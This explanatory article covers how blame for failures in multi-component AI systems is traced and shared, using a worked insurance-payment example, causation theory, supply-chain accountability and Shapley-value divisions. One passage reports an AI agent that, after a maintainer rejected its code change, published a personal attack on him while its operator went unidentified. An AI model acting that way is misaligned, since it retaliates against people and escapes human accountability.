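# Tracing failures in composed AI systems to the component at fault

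## What does it mean to say that one part of an AI system was at fault?

Failure attribution means identifying which part of a system, and often which step in its work, was responsible for a wrong result. It matters more in artificial intelligence than it once did because many AI products now combine several models and tools. A firm may connect a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) to a search tool and a company database, have a second model make a decision based on the results, and have a third check that decision. The parts may come from different suppliers. When the system gets something wrong, engineers tend to start by asking which part was at fault so that they know what to repair. The person who bears the loss tends to start with the same question, to find out who is accountable.

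### Components, failures and faults

Much of the vocabulary comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system. The subdivision stops at a part whose internal structure nobody can discern or nobody needs to know. So what counts as a component depends partly on where the investigator chooses to stop looking.

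In an AI system, tracing a fault can reasonably stop at any component with its own inputs and outputs, such as a model, a tool, a checker, or a retriever, which fetches documents or passages relevant to a request. A composed pipeline is a system in which several such components pass results to one another to complete a task. A monolithic model is a single model that does the whole task internally, with no recorded hand-over between parts. An interface is the point where one component hands something to another, together with any rules about what may pass. The integrator is the person or firm that assembles the components into a working system, and may have built none of them.

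A failure is a wrong final outcome of the whole system. A fault occurs when one component departs from its specification, whether or not a failure follows. The specification is what the component was supposed to do, and in practice it can be a signed contract, a line in a prompt, or an unwritten expectation.

Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" differently, to mean the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may later lead to a failure. Their usage suits engineers who want to remove causes of any kind. The narrower sense works better for questions of blame, because it distinguishes doing something wrong from causing a failure. Their analysis also shows why this distinction is needed. Many errors never reach the output, because the system may overwrite the bad value or never use it. A system can also fail because its specification did not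 properly describe its purpose, so a failure can occur even when no component is faulty.

### A wrong insurance payment

An invented case shows the terms at work. An insurer handles claims with four components. The Reader extracts the amount of the loss from the claim form, and the Retriever finds the policy clause that applies. The Decider computes the payment by subtracting the deductible, the share of a loss that the policyholder bears. The Checker approves the result. On one claim the true loss is €1,200 and the deductible is €200, so the insurer owes €1,000. What happens is this:

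| Component | Output in this run | Output in a run without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Loss of €1,700 | Loss of €1,200 |
| Retriever | Old clause, deductible €100 | Current clause, deductible €200 |
| Decider | Payment of €1,600 | Payment of €1,000 |
| Checker | Approves €1,600 | Approves €1,000 |

The failure is an overpayment of €600. The Reader's figure and the Retriever's clause are faults on any sensible reading of what those two components were for. The Decider subtracted correctly, but its inputs were the wrong loss and the wrong deductible. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a component that delivers a wrong result across its interface has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the next component. Whether the Checker failed depends on whether its job was to confirm that €1,700 less €100 is €1,600, which it did, or to compare the payment with the form and the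 policy in force, which it did not do. How to divide the €600 among the four components is a further question with several competing answers.

### Cause, departure and answerability

Suppose an engineer at the insurer says, "It was the Retriever's fault." She may mean that the Retriever caused the overpayment, that it didn't meet its specification, or that someone should be held responsible.

Each of the engineer's three claims can be true while another is false, but in ordinary speech we treat them as one, with good reason. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarises the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, on which we blame moral agents for harms they caused by faulty actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* spells out the two conditions, that the act caused the harm and that the agent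 was at fault because the act made harm inappropriately likely. When a person meets both conditions, it seems to follow that this person should answer for the harm.

A component can depart from its specification without causing the failure. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015), which sets out to define causation for security protocols, opens with an example from the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a commercial flight, and the plane goes into a locked dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the maintenance staff caused the dive by failing to replace a mechanical part. Datta and colleagues suggest that someone might lose their licence for a departure alone, while causing a fatal crash could mean prison. Similarly, suppose the Retriever returns an out-of-date clause with the same deductible as the current one, and the insurer overpays because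 the Reader misreads the form. The Retriever has departed from its specification, but the old clause did not contribute to the overpayment.

In the same paper's main example, a program helps cause a failure without departing from its specification. A user wants to log in to a server and asks for its public key, which lets the user send a password that only the server can decipher. An adversary intercepts the request and sends a different key. As the protocol requires, the user asks three notaries whether the key is genuine. All three falsely confirm it, so the user sends the password, and the adversary takes over the account. The user's program followed its specification throughout, but Datta and colleagues count the user's actions among the causes because the lies alone could not have produced the break-in. The Decider's subtraction contributed to the overpayment in much the same way.

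The notary example also shows a problem with the causal claim. The simplest test, which Datta and colleagues trace to Hume, treats an event as a cause if the result would not have occurred without it. If any one notary had told the truth, the other two would still have made a majority and the user would still have sent the password. The test therefore implies, absurdly, that none of the notaries was a cause.

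Datta and colleagues instead work from the log of what happened. They first look for a minimal opening portion of the log that is enough to reproduce the violation on its own. They then remove "progress enablers", actions that had to occur for a program to continue but whose content made no difference. One notary's reply is a progress enabler because the user was waiting for it, but the other two notaries' false confirmations were enough to decide the vote. The method yields three alternative sets of causes, each with a different pair of notaries, depending on which notary's reply the analyst treats as the progress enabler.

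Answerability can be separate from both cause and departure. Cooper and colleagues point out that some people may have to answer for a harm they are not directly responsible for, because they are wealthy, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position. A retriever cannot answer for anything. Cooper and colleagues treat blaming the computer as a form of scapegoating, because it hides the people who should come forward. The one who must answer for the Retriever is therefore a person or firm behind it, perhaps the supplier, the integrator, or whoever was supposed to keep the policy library up to date.

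Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), describe employers who give staff software that proposes decisions. The staff often had little or no say in adopting it. They must get through cases faster than before while critically reviewing proposals from a system whose workings they do not know, yet in many settings they still bear final responsibility. Adensamer and colleagues object that responsibility should never exceed a person's practical power to decide. They have reason to object only because organisations can and do hold people answerable for results they had very little influence on.

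### How researchers turn "responsible" into a rule

Some formal work tries to connect the claim that a component caused a failure with the claim that it departed from its proper behaviour. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) summarises an approach by Gössler and colleagues in which every component has a local contract that describes its proper behaviour. To link a component's departure from its contract to the failure of the whole system, the analyst takes the record of a failed run and replaces what the faulty component did with the output it would have given under its contract. This requires a contract for each component, which an integrator working with general-purpose models may not have. *Programs as Actual Causes* objects that the approach treats components as black boxes, so the analyst cannot construct a run in which the corrected component and its neighbours interact in a new way.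 That looks like a serious limitation for language models, since a changed input can make the next model behave quite differently.

Research on systems built from several language models tends to ask for one name and one moment. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, writes the task as a function

$$(I,t) = f(\Omega,\tau,q) \quad \text{if } Z(\tau)=1,$$

where $\Omega$ is the system's configuration, $q$ is the user's request, and $\tau$ is the trace, the ordered record of one run. The condition $Z(\tau)=1$ means that an evaluation has judged the outcome anomalous. The function then returns the responsible component $I$ and the step $t$ at which the failure entered. If the run came out right, it returns nothing, so harmless faults are invisible to it. The survey allows that the formula could extend to several components and steps. The formula does not fix what "responsible" means,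 though, and here the published rules diverge.

*DCFA* (2026), which proposes an attribution method, looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, on the grounds that this is the most useful place to make a repair. This point is often called the decisive step, and its definition is mainly causal. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which also involves the duties of each component. Suppose one component invents a fact, and a verifier two steps later has the explicit job of catching such inventions. If the verifier misses it, the failure belongs to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then. Applying this rule requires knowing what each component was for, so in the insurance case the verdict would depend on the Checker's job description.

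*VerifyMAS* (2026) uses another rule. Its prompt lets the attributing model name several components, but excludes any that only followed a faulty component's instructions, unless its own action also contributed. The reasoning behind this rule would seem to excuse the Decider, although the Decider received wrong figures, not wrong instructions. Two investigators who agree on the facts of the same trace could therefore name different components because they follow different rules, and an accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which rule determined the correct answers.

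### Accountability to a forum

Naming the component at fault does not by itself hold anyone to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on the European Union, gives an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal, or a superior. The forum can question the actor and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

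Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often effective at securing redress. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. An insurer that published the full trace of the €1,600 payment and then declined to discuss it would be transparent but not accountable, because no forum would have questioned it or judged its conduct.

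This definition doesn't mention a faulty part. The supposed need to identify one comes from the actor's conduct, because a forum has to know whose conduct to ask about, and an actor can justify only what it did or was in charge of. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists identifiable actors and records that make their actions traceable among the requirements of accountability.

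Security standards go further and include tracing in the definition of accountability. In one sense given in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, an individual is "answerable to proper authority" for the loss or misuse of equipment. In another, an entity's actions must be "traced uniquely to that entity", which, according to the glossary, supports deterrence, fault isolation and legal action. Under a separate NIST principle, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), actions should be traced to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". In the example of the old policy clause, unique tracing might stop at the Retriever, while this principle extends the tracing to the insurer.

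Even a perfect trace of the run would leave some of the forum's questions unanswered. It would show that the Retriever returned the old clause, but perhaps not why that clause was still available or who decided that nobody needed to remove it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) therefore calls for records of how and for what purpose a system was created, as well as how it worked.

Attribution also affects whether the consequences are fair. Bovens thinks it morally far more adequate to judge officials by their actual contributions than by their formal positions, which requires knowing what each official contributed. Datta and colleagues add that punishment deters future violations if it reaches the agents whose departures caused the harm.

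But Bovens also describes forums that hold the organisation itself to account for the collective outcome, precisely because too many hands were involved to sort out who did what. The insurer paid €1,600 on a claim worth €1,000 whichever component went wrong, and an auditor can demand an explanation without knowing which one did. The insurer needs to know more when it wants to recover the money from a supplier or decide which component to replace.

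## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account when many people and firms contribute?

The insurer probably did not build all four components itself. Suppose it rents the Decider, a general-purpose language model, from a cloud provider and buys the Reader from a company that specialises in scanned forms. A contractor built the Retriever, which searches the policy department's document library, and the insurer's own engineers wrote the Checker. The out-of-date clause was still in the library because the policy department had added the new version without deleting the old one. The department assumed that the Retriever would pick the latest version, while the contractor assumed that the department would delete anything out of date. No contract covered outdated clauses, so both can give an auditor a plausible excuse.

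### Many hands and three other barriers

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both placing the responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and spreading it over the group as a whole. He preferred to ask of each official whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. At the insurer, that would mean asking what the clerk who added the new clause knew about how the Retriever chooses between versions. The inquiry could easily end with several people who each contributed a little and each have a partial excuse.

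Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, explain how each barrier works. Many hands make it unclear who caused a harm. Calling errors "bugs" presents them as a natural hazard of programming, which makes it unclear whether anyone did anything wrong. The third barrier is scapegoating the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software firms claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products cause.

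Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels, which can all operate at once. No single person in a company makes every development decision. Different groups of engineers write different modules, and some modules come from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware, so a fault may lie in the code, the machine, or the connection between them.

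### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning model passes through more stages than ordinary software, and different people can work on each stage. Someone turns a business problem into a task that a model can learn, others collect the data, and still others choose a type of model, train many versions, pick one and monitor it in use. Cooper and colleagues point out that a bias can enter with the dataset and grow when developers select the final version.

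Firms also reuse whole models that others have trained. Many people have already contributed to such a model before it becomes part of the next system, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a recursive turn in Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. Reuse also creates a gap between the general use the maker designed the model for and what the buyer does with it. The maker could share the blame if it never clearly stated what the model was suitable for. The insurer and its cloud provider could argue at length about whether anyone offered the Decider as a tool for calculating payments.

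The "bugs" excuse also becomes more plausible, because statistical models make errors even when everybody has done their work properly. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 per cent of the time. When it misses a tumour, the developers can say that the model is performing as promised overall. If nobody accepts that as an answer to one patient's harm, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if that fails too, they can go back to the error rate. Cooper and colleagues reply that the error rate itself results from human decisions.

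Cooper and colleagues also give an example of people refusing to excuse a harm as inevitable. Computer scientists could have treated discriminatory outputs as an unavoidable effect of biased historical data, but many of them set out to correct the problem. What counts as inevitable therefore depends partly on what other people will tolerate. Cooper and colleagues are similarly hopeful about tracing harms through reused models, which they call "an addressable technical challenge". This is a judgement, since their paper is conceptual and does not test a tracing method.

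### Chains of services

Many AI components are now services that customers use over the internet. The supplier runs the model on its own machines, so customers cannot inspect it as they could a module copied into their own program. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that these arrangements make accountability harder to allocate, because responsibility is spread over several firms and each firm can see the chain only as far as what they call the "accountability horizon". Chains also cross borders, which gives firms a chance to choose the more lenient regulator. In an interview with ai@cam (2023), a University of Cambridge initiative, Cobbe and Singh add that each actor has a different view of the chain, which makes it difficult to make an informed decision about which service suits a given purpose. A review of their paper on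 Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss recent scholarship, notes that most proposed rules assume some entity has the power to control the system, when often none does.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why the firm at the end of the chain may not know what risks it has taken on. A supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when technologies from different suppliers interact. More disclosure would help when a supplier is withholding information, but a supplier cannot disclose what it does not know, and neither the contractor nor the policy department knew about the old clause. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". They also cite the Mills Review, published by the UK's financial regulator in 2026, which warns that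 a regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" behind an AI system's decision.

Researchers have begun to map these chains. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model providers and ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022. A language model then extracted relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 if those that appear only rarely are excluded. It contains loops as well as chains, and a firm can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another.

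Our auditor could use the map to see which firms the Reader's seller relies on, but not which of them contributed to a particular claim, because the map records relationships between organisations, and one supplier may offer dozens of models. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals and that coverage is densest around the large providers they started from, so the contractor who built the Retriever might well not appear at all.

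### How engineers see their own part

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about which harms they thought they were responsible for addressing. The sample covered four continents and included employees of eight companies, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one of the interviewees were men.

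The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Those who made general-purpose tools felt the furthest from any consequences. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and whose customer has used the pipe for gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun." Another, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had built it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead who worked nearer to the customer, at a company that sold virtual-reality services to the defence industry, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

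Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the inside of the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but they argue that it also teaches engineers to treat anything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. People treated ethics paperwork the same way. One team left its model card, a short document about a model's uses and limits, to a contractor. A researcher who talked to customers thought he might be better placed than an engineer to fill in the ethics assessment, but said it was "not my role".

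The interviews are convincing evidence that engineers talk this way, but weaker evidence that modularity is the reason. Widder and Nafus had no comparison group working on systems that weren't divided into modules, and they mention profit incentives as another influence. Some participants acted well beyond their own module. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Another let a project lapse after an engineer watched the client's videos of garment workers, whose days ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised the system would record their breaks as idleness.

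A supplier can also use the same reasoning as an excuse after a failure. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with 27 other AI professionals. One, a machine-learning engineer, recalled how an aircraft maker might blame a supplier and thought AI developers could do the same: "I am just using someone else's component."

### Unknown culprits and missing ones

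The auditor may be unable to find out who is at fault because the records are poor or another firm holds them. But even with every record, she might find that nobody did anything seriously wrong. Suppose the Decider receives the right loss and the right deductible but, once in many thousands of claims, subtracts incorrectly for no reason anyone can discover. She can trace the error to the Decider, but it is still unclear whether any person is to blame.

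The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this second situation a "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises the argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but a learning machine can behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Krook applies this argument to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision. Neither the developer nor the user who instructed the agent can predict what it will do, and the agent has no legal personhood.

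Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that a harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly somebody's fault. If everyone took proper care, the harm resembles an accident and nobody deserves blame. If a designer, manufacturer or regulator let an unacceptably risky machine into use, they are to blame for that decision, even though they could not foresee the particular harm. Daniel Tigard (2021) also rejects the gap, arguing that holding someone responsible covers more practices than proponents of the gap assume. John Danaher (2022) accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the blame for it.

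The argument from indirect blame works fairly well for the Decider's rare mistake. The insurer could not have predicted which claim would go wrong, but it knew that language models make mistakes, and it chose how much checking to pay for. If that choice was careless, someone is to blame. But several people probably made the choice together, each relying on what a supplier had told them, so the problem of many hands recurs at an earlier stage. Even if the choice was reasonable, the policyholder may still have lost money. Whether she can recover it depends on liability law, which in some cases does not require anyone to have been at fault.

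Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, accountability is impossible unless the arrangement changes, because nobody is available to answer to a forum. They wrote 20 questions to diagnose such arrangements, each covering one condition, and detected 17 of the conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who operated it.

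The incident does not fully support the larger claim. There was an operator all along, so at least part of the problem that week was not knowing who it was. Several of the 20 conditions also concern the fact that software cannot be punished, which shows only that software is the wrong party to pursue. One interviewee, a computer science professor, compared this to being bitten by a dog, where you sue the owner.

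### The nearest human

Blame for a failure often falls on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 article of that name, she describes how blaming a human operator who had limited control over an automated system protects the system's reputation when it fails. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Others have seen the same pattern in the treatment of the safety driver after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

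Suppliers can shift responsibility to users before anything goes wrong. In the case studies in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), the developers of a medical system thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. Cooper and colleagues describe "the human user as scapegoat", where a manufacturer says that the user misused a product whose interface was unclear or misleading. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

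Suppose the insurer replaces its Checker with a clerk who has twenty seconds for each claim and cannot open the policy library. The trace will correctly show that the clerk approved €1,600. A rule that places the fault at the point where failure became inevitable, as in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would probably point to her, because she had the last chance to stop the payment. Adensamer and colleagues' principle that responsibility should not exceed practical power would excuse her, but applying it requires facts that an ordinary trace leaves out, such as how long she had and what she could look up.

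### Does dividing the work divide the responsibility?

One proposed remedy for the problem of many hands is to define each person's responsibilities more clearly. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, observe that engineers may expect managers or compliance staff to consider a product's social effects, while managers may see their duty as producing good products and revenue. They call for "a concrete division of labor" to settle who is accountable. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a model of each role's responsibilities in building safety-critical AI. It also reports Thompson's proposal to add oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different entities.

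Widder and Nafus give reason to expect the opposite. Their participants already had a division of labour and used it to explain why harm was not their concern. Yet one of the three ways forward that Widder and Nafus consider, while recognising the irony, is to define more exactly what belongs in a developer's module and what belongs to sales, legal and other staff. Someone with authority over more than one module would have to draw the lines, and problems that fit into no module would remain. The other two ways forward are to strengthen the connections between firms, or to give up modular development and build each system closely with the people it will affect.

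The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between kinds of problem. *Implementing Ethics in AI* found that developers felt accountable for errors in their programs and could deal with them, but had no means of addressing wider social effects. Division of labour seems to assign responsibility reasonably well for whatever a component's specification covers. If the Reader misreads a form, its supplier can't easily claim that reading forms was someone else's job. But no one was responsible for the old clause, because it fell between two jobs. The contract could have made the Retriever's supplier responsible by requiring the Retriever to check effective dates, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem to include that requirement.

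Not all problems of this kind are foreseeable, and the parts may not be as separate as a contract implies. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. So somebody needs to be responsible for what the individual specifications leave out. The integrator is the obvious candidate, since it chose the components and decided how to connect them. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the firm that uses the system, but they object to placing all of it on any one party, because that party would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

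An integrator can learn more about its components by asking more of its suppliers. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers routinely request model cards and back them with contractual obligations, as buyers of physical goods often do. This works best when the supplier does not want to lose the customer. Nguyen and colleagues note that dominant model providers set the terms for the firms that build on them. Our insurer could therefore probably get a promise about effective dates from its contractor more easily than a promise about arithmetic from the Decider's provider.

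## How can blame be divided among several contributing parts?

Suppose the insurer and its suppliers stop arguing about who should have deleted the old clause and agree to split the €600 loss according to what each firm's component contributed. They still need a way to measure contributions. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have proposed several, and these give different answers for this insurance claim.

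Every method compares what happened with what would have happened if some component had worked properly, so the firms must first agree on what would have happened. This example assumes that the Checker's job was to compare the payment with the form and the policy in force, and that doing so would have corrected any wrong amount. With a correct Reader but the old clause, the insurer would have paid €1,200 less €100, or €1,100. With the current clause but the misread form, it would have paid €1,500. The payment would therefore have been right with a correct Checker, or with both a correct Reader and a correct Retriever. The Decider subtracted correctly, so its share is zero in these calculations.

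### The but-for test and overlapping causes

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which asks whether the result would have occurred without the event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes it as standard in law. This is the test that failed to pick out any of the three lying notaries. Here it picks out the Checker, because a correct Checker would have prevented the wrong payment. The Reader is not a but-for cause, because the old clause would still have made the payment wrong, and neither is the Retriever, because the misread form would have had the same effect.

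Each of these two suppliers therefore escapes blame because of the other's mistake. If the Retriever had worked properly, the Reader's misreading would have been a but-for cause. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives an example from politics. If Mr B beats Mr G by six votes to five, each of the six voters is a but-for cause of his victory. If he wins 11–0, none of his voters is, because no single vote would have changed the result.

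### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001. They describe a situation with variables, such as how each person voted, and equations that show how some variables depend on others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would have depended on it under some contingency, meaning a change to certain other facts. If any five of the eleven voters had switched to Mr G, the vote would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been critical, so all eleven votes are causes. In the claims case, the payment would have depended on the Reader if the current clause had been in place of the old one. The misreading is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the old clause.

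Without restrictions on the contingencies, too many things would count as causes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her throw passes if we suppose that Billy did not throw. But Billy's throw also passes if we suppose that Suzy did not throw, even though his rock hit nothing. Halpern and Pearl deal with this by adding variables for whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. They also exclude irrelevant details, so Suzy's throwing and sneezing does not count as a cause of the breakage.

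Deciding which contingencies to allow has turned out to be difficult. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 after a counterexample. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern argued that equations alone are not enough and added a theory of what normally happens. His 2015 version is simpler and stricter. It lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, the Reader's mistake is no longer a cause by itself, because the Retriever did not return the current clause. The two mistakes together are a cause, and each is "part of" that cause. Halpern thinks what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any version is right, only that it is useful.

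Even with an agreed definition, people can disagree about the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. For example, if the model has a variable for the amount the Decider wrote down, the Decider is a but-for cause, because writing €1,000 would have prevented the overpayment. If the variable is instead whether the Decider subtracted correctly, the Decider is not a but-for cause. Halpern considers this dependence a strength, since it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. For a supplier facing a bill, it also means that whoever draws up the model has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

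### Degrees of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, so a voter in an 11–0 landslide is as much a cause as a voter in a 6–5 squeaker. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility,

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this event. If the event is not a cause at all, the degree is zero. Each voter has degree 1 in the 6–5 election, because no other change is needed, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, because five other votes must change first.

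For the wrong payment, the Checker has degree 1. The Reader has degree 1/2 because one other component, the Retriever, must be corrected before the Reader's own mistake makes the difference. The Retriever also has degree 1/2, because the Reader must be corrected before the Retriever's mistake does. These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. The firms could scale them to add up to 1, but the definition doesn't require this.

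Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A lone voter who elects Mr B 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each of his supporters in a 100–99 election, though one of the hundred might reasonably feel less responsible. The basic formula also doesn't account for the size of a contribution. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They suggest weighting each contribution. But their porch can hold 999 pounds, so either load alone would have been safe, and both people are critical whatever the weights. The weights matter only where causes overlap. If we weight the Reader's mistake at €500 and the Retriever's at €100, their degrees become 5/6 and 1/6, while the Checker's stays at 1.

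Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a separate quantity that depends on what someone knew. A person's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Blame in this sense applies only to people, such as the engineers who released a Checker that never opened the policy. If they believed that one claim in fifty would reach it with a wrong amount, their degree of blame for a wrong payment on any given claim is 0.02. If a proper trial would have shown them that the true figure was one in five, and we judge them by what they should have known, it is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer's job may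 be to convince the court which of the two states of knowledge to use.

The idea that responsibility shrinks when others contribute is contestable. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. A judge who followed this principle could accept their arithmetic and still refuse to treat the Reader's 1/2 as a reduction in its responsibility.

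### Sharing out the loss

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. Let $v(S)$ be the improvement that results from correcting the set of components $S$ and leaving the rest as they were. With $n$ components in all, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

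The bracket is the improvement from correcting $i$ when the components in $S$ are already correct. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those components come before $i$. So we correct the components one at a time, note how much each correction adds, and average over every order.

With three components there are six orders. The table shows how much of the €600 overpayment each correction removes.

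| Order of correction | Checker | Reader | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, Reader, Retriever | €600 | €0 | €0 |
| Checker, Retriever, Reader | €600 | €0 | €0 |
| Reader, Checker, Retriever | €100 | €500 | €0 |
| Reader, Retriever, Checker | €0 | €500 | €100 |
| Retriever, Checker, Reader | €500 | €0 | €100 |
| Retriever, Reader, Checker | €0 | €500 | €100 |
| **Average** | **€300** | **€250** | **€50** |

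The firms could instead score the outcome as right or wrong. Correcting the Checker is then what makes the payment right in four of the six orders, and correcting the Reader or the Retriever is what does so in one order each. The shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Of the €600, the Reader's supplier would pay €100 instead of €250, and the Retriever's contractor €100 instead of €50. A regulator who cares whether customers receive the correct amount might prefer this score, while an insurer recovering money would presumably prefer one measured in euros.

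The division of blame can also depend on how the insurer bought its components. Suppose one supplier had sold the Reader and the Retriever as a single intake service. Correcting either that service or the Checker would then make the payment right, so each gets 1/2 on the right-or-wrong score. As separate components, the Reader and the Retriever got only 1/3 between them, so a supplier could reduce its bill by splitting its product in two. The euro score avoids this problem in this case, because the two parts together bear €300 either way.

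### Properties that no method combines

One way to choose between methods is to list what a fair division should look like and see which method qualifies. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, did this for groups of agents that make a series of decisions towards a common goal. They measured the group's loss as the gap between the best result it could have achieved on average and the result it did achieve. Four of their properties are enough to cause trouble:

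- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the loss receive equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent whose improvement would never help receives none.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent does better while the others carry on as before, its blame does not rise.

No method can have all four properties. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. They earn nothing if both choose 0, 0.9 if either chooses 1, and 2 otherwise. If both choose 0, they earn 2 less than they could have. Either could have prevented this loss alone, so by symmetry and efficiency each receives blame of 1. Now suppose the first agent switches to 1. The pair earns 0.9, so the loss falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer change the result, so by invariance it receives no blame, and by efficiency the first receives all 1.1. The first agent's blame has therefore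 risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch improved the result.

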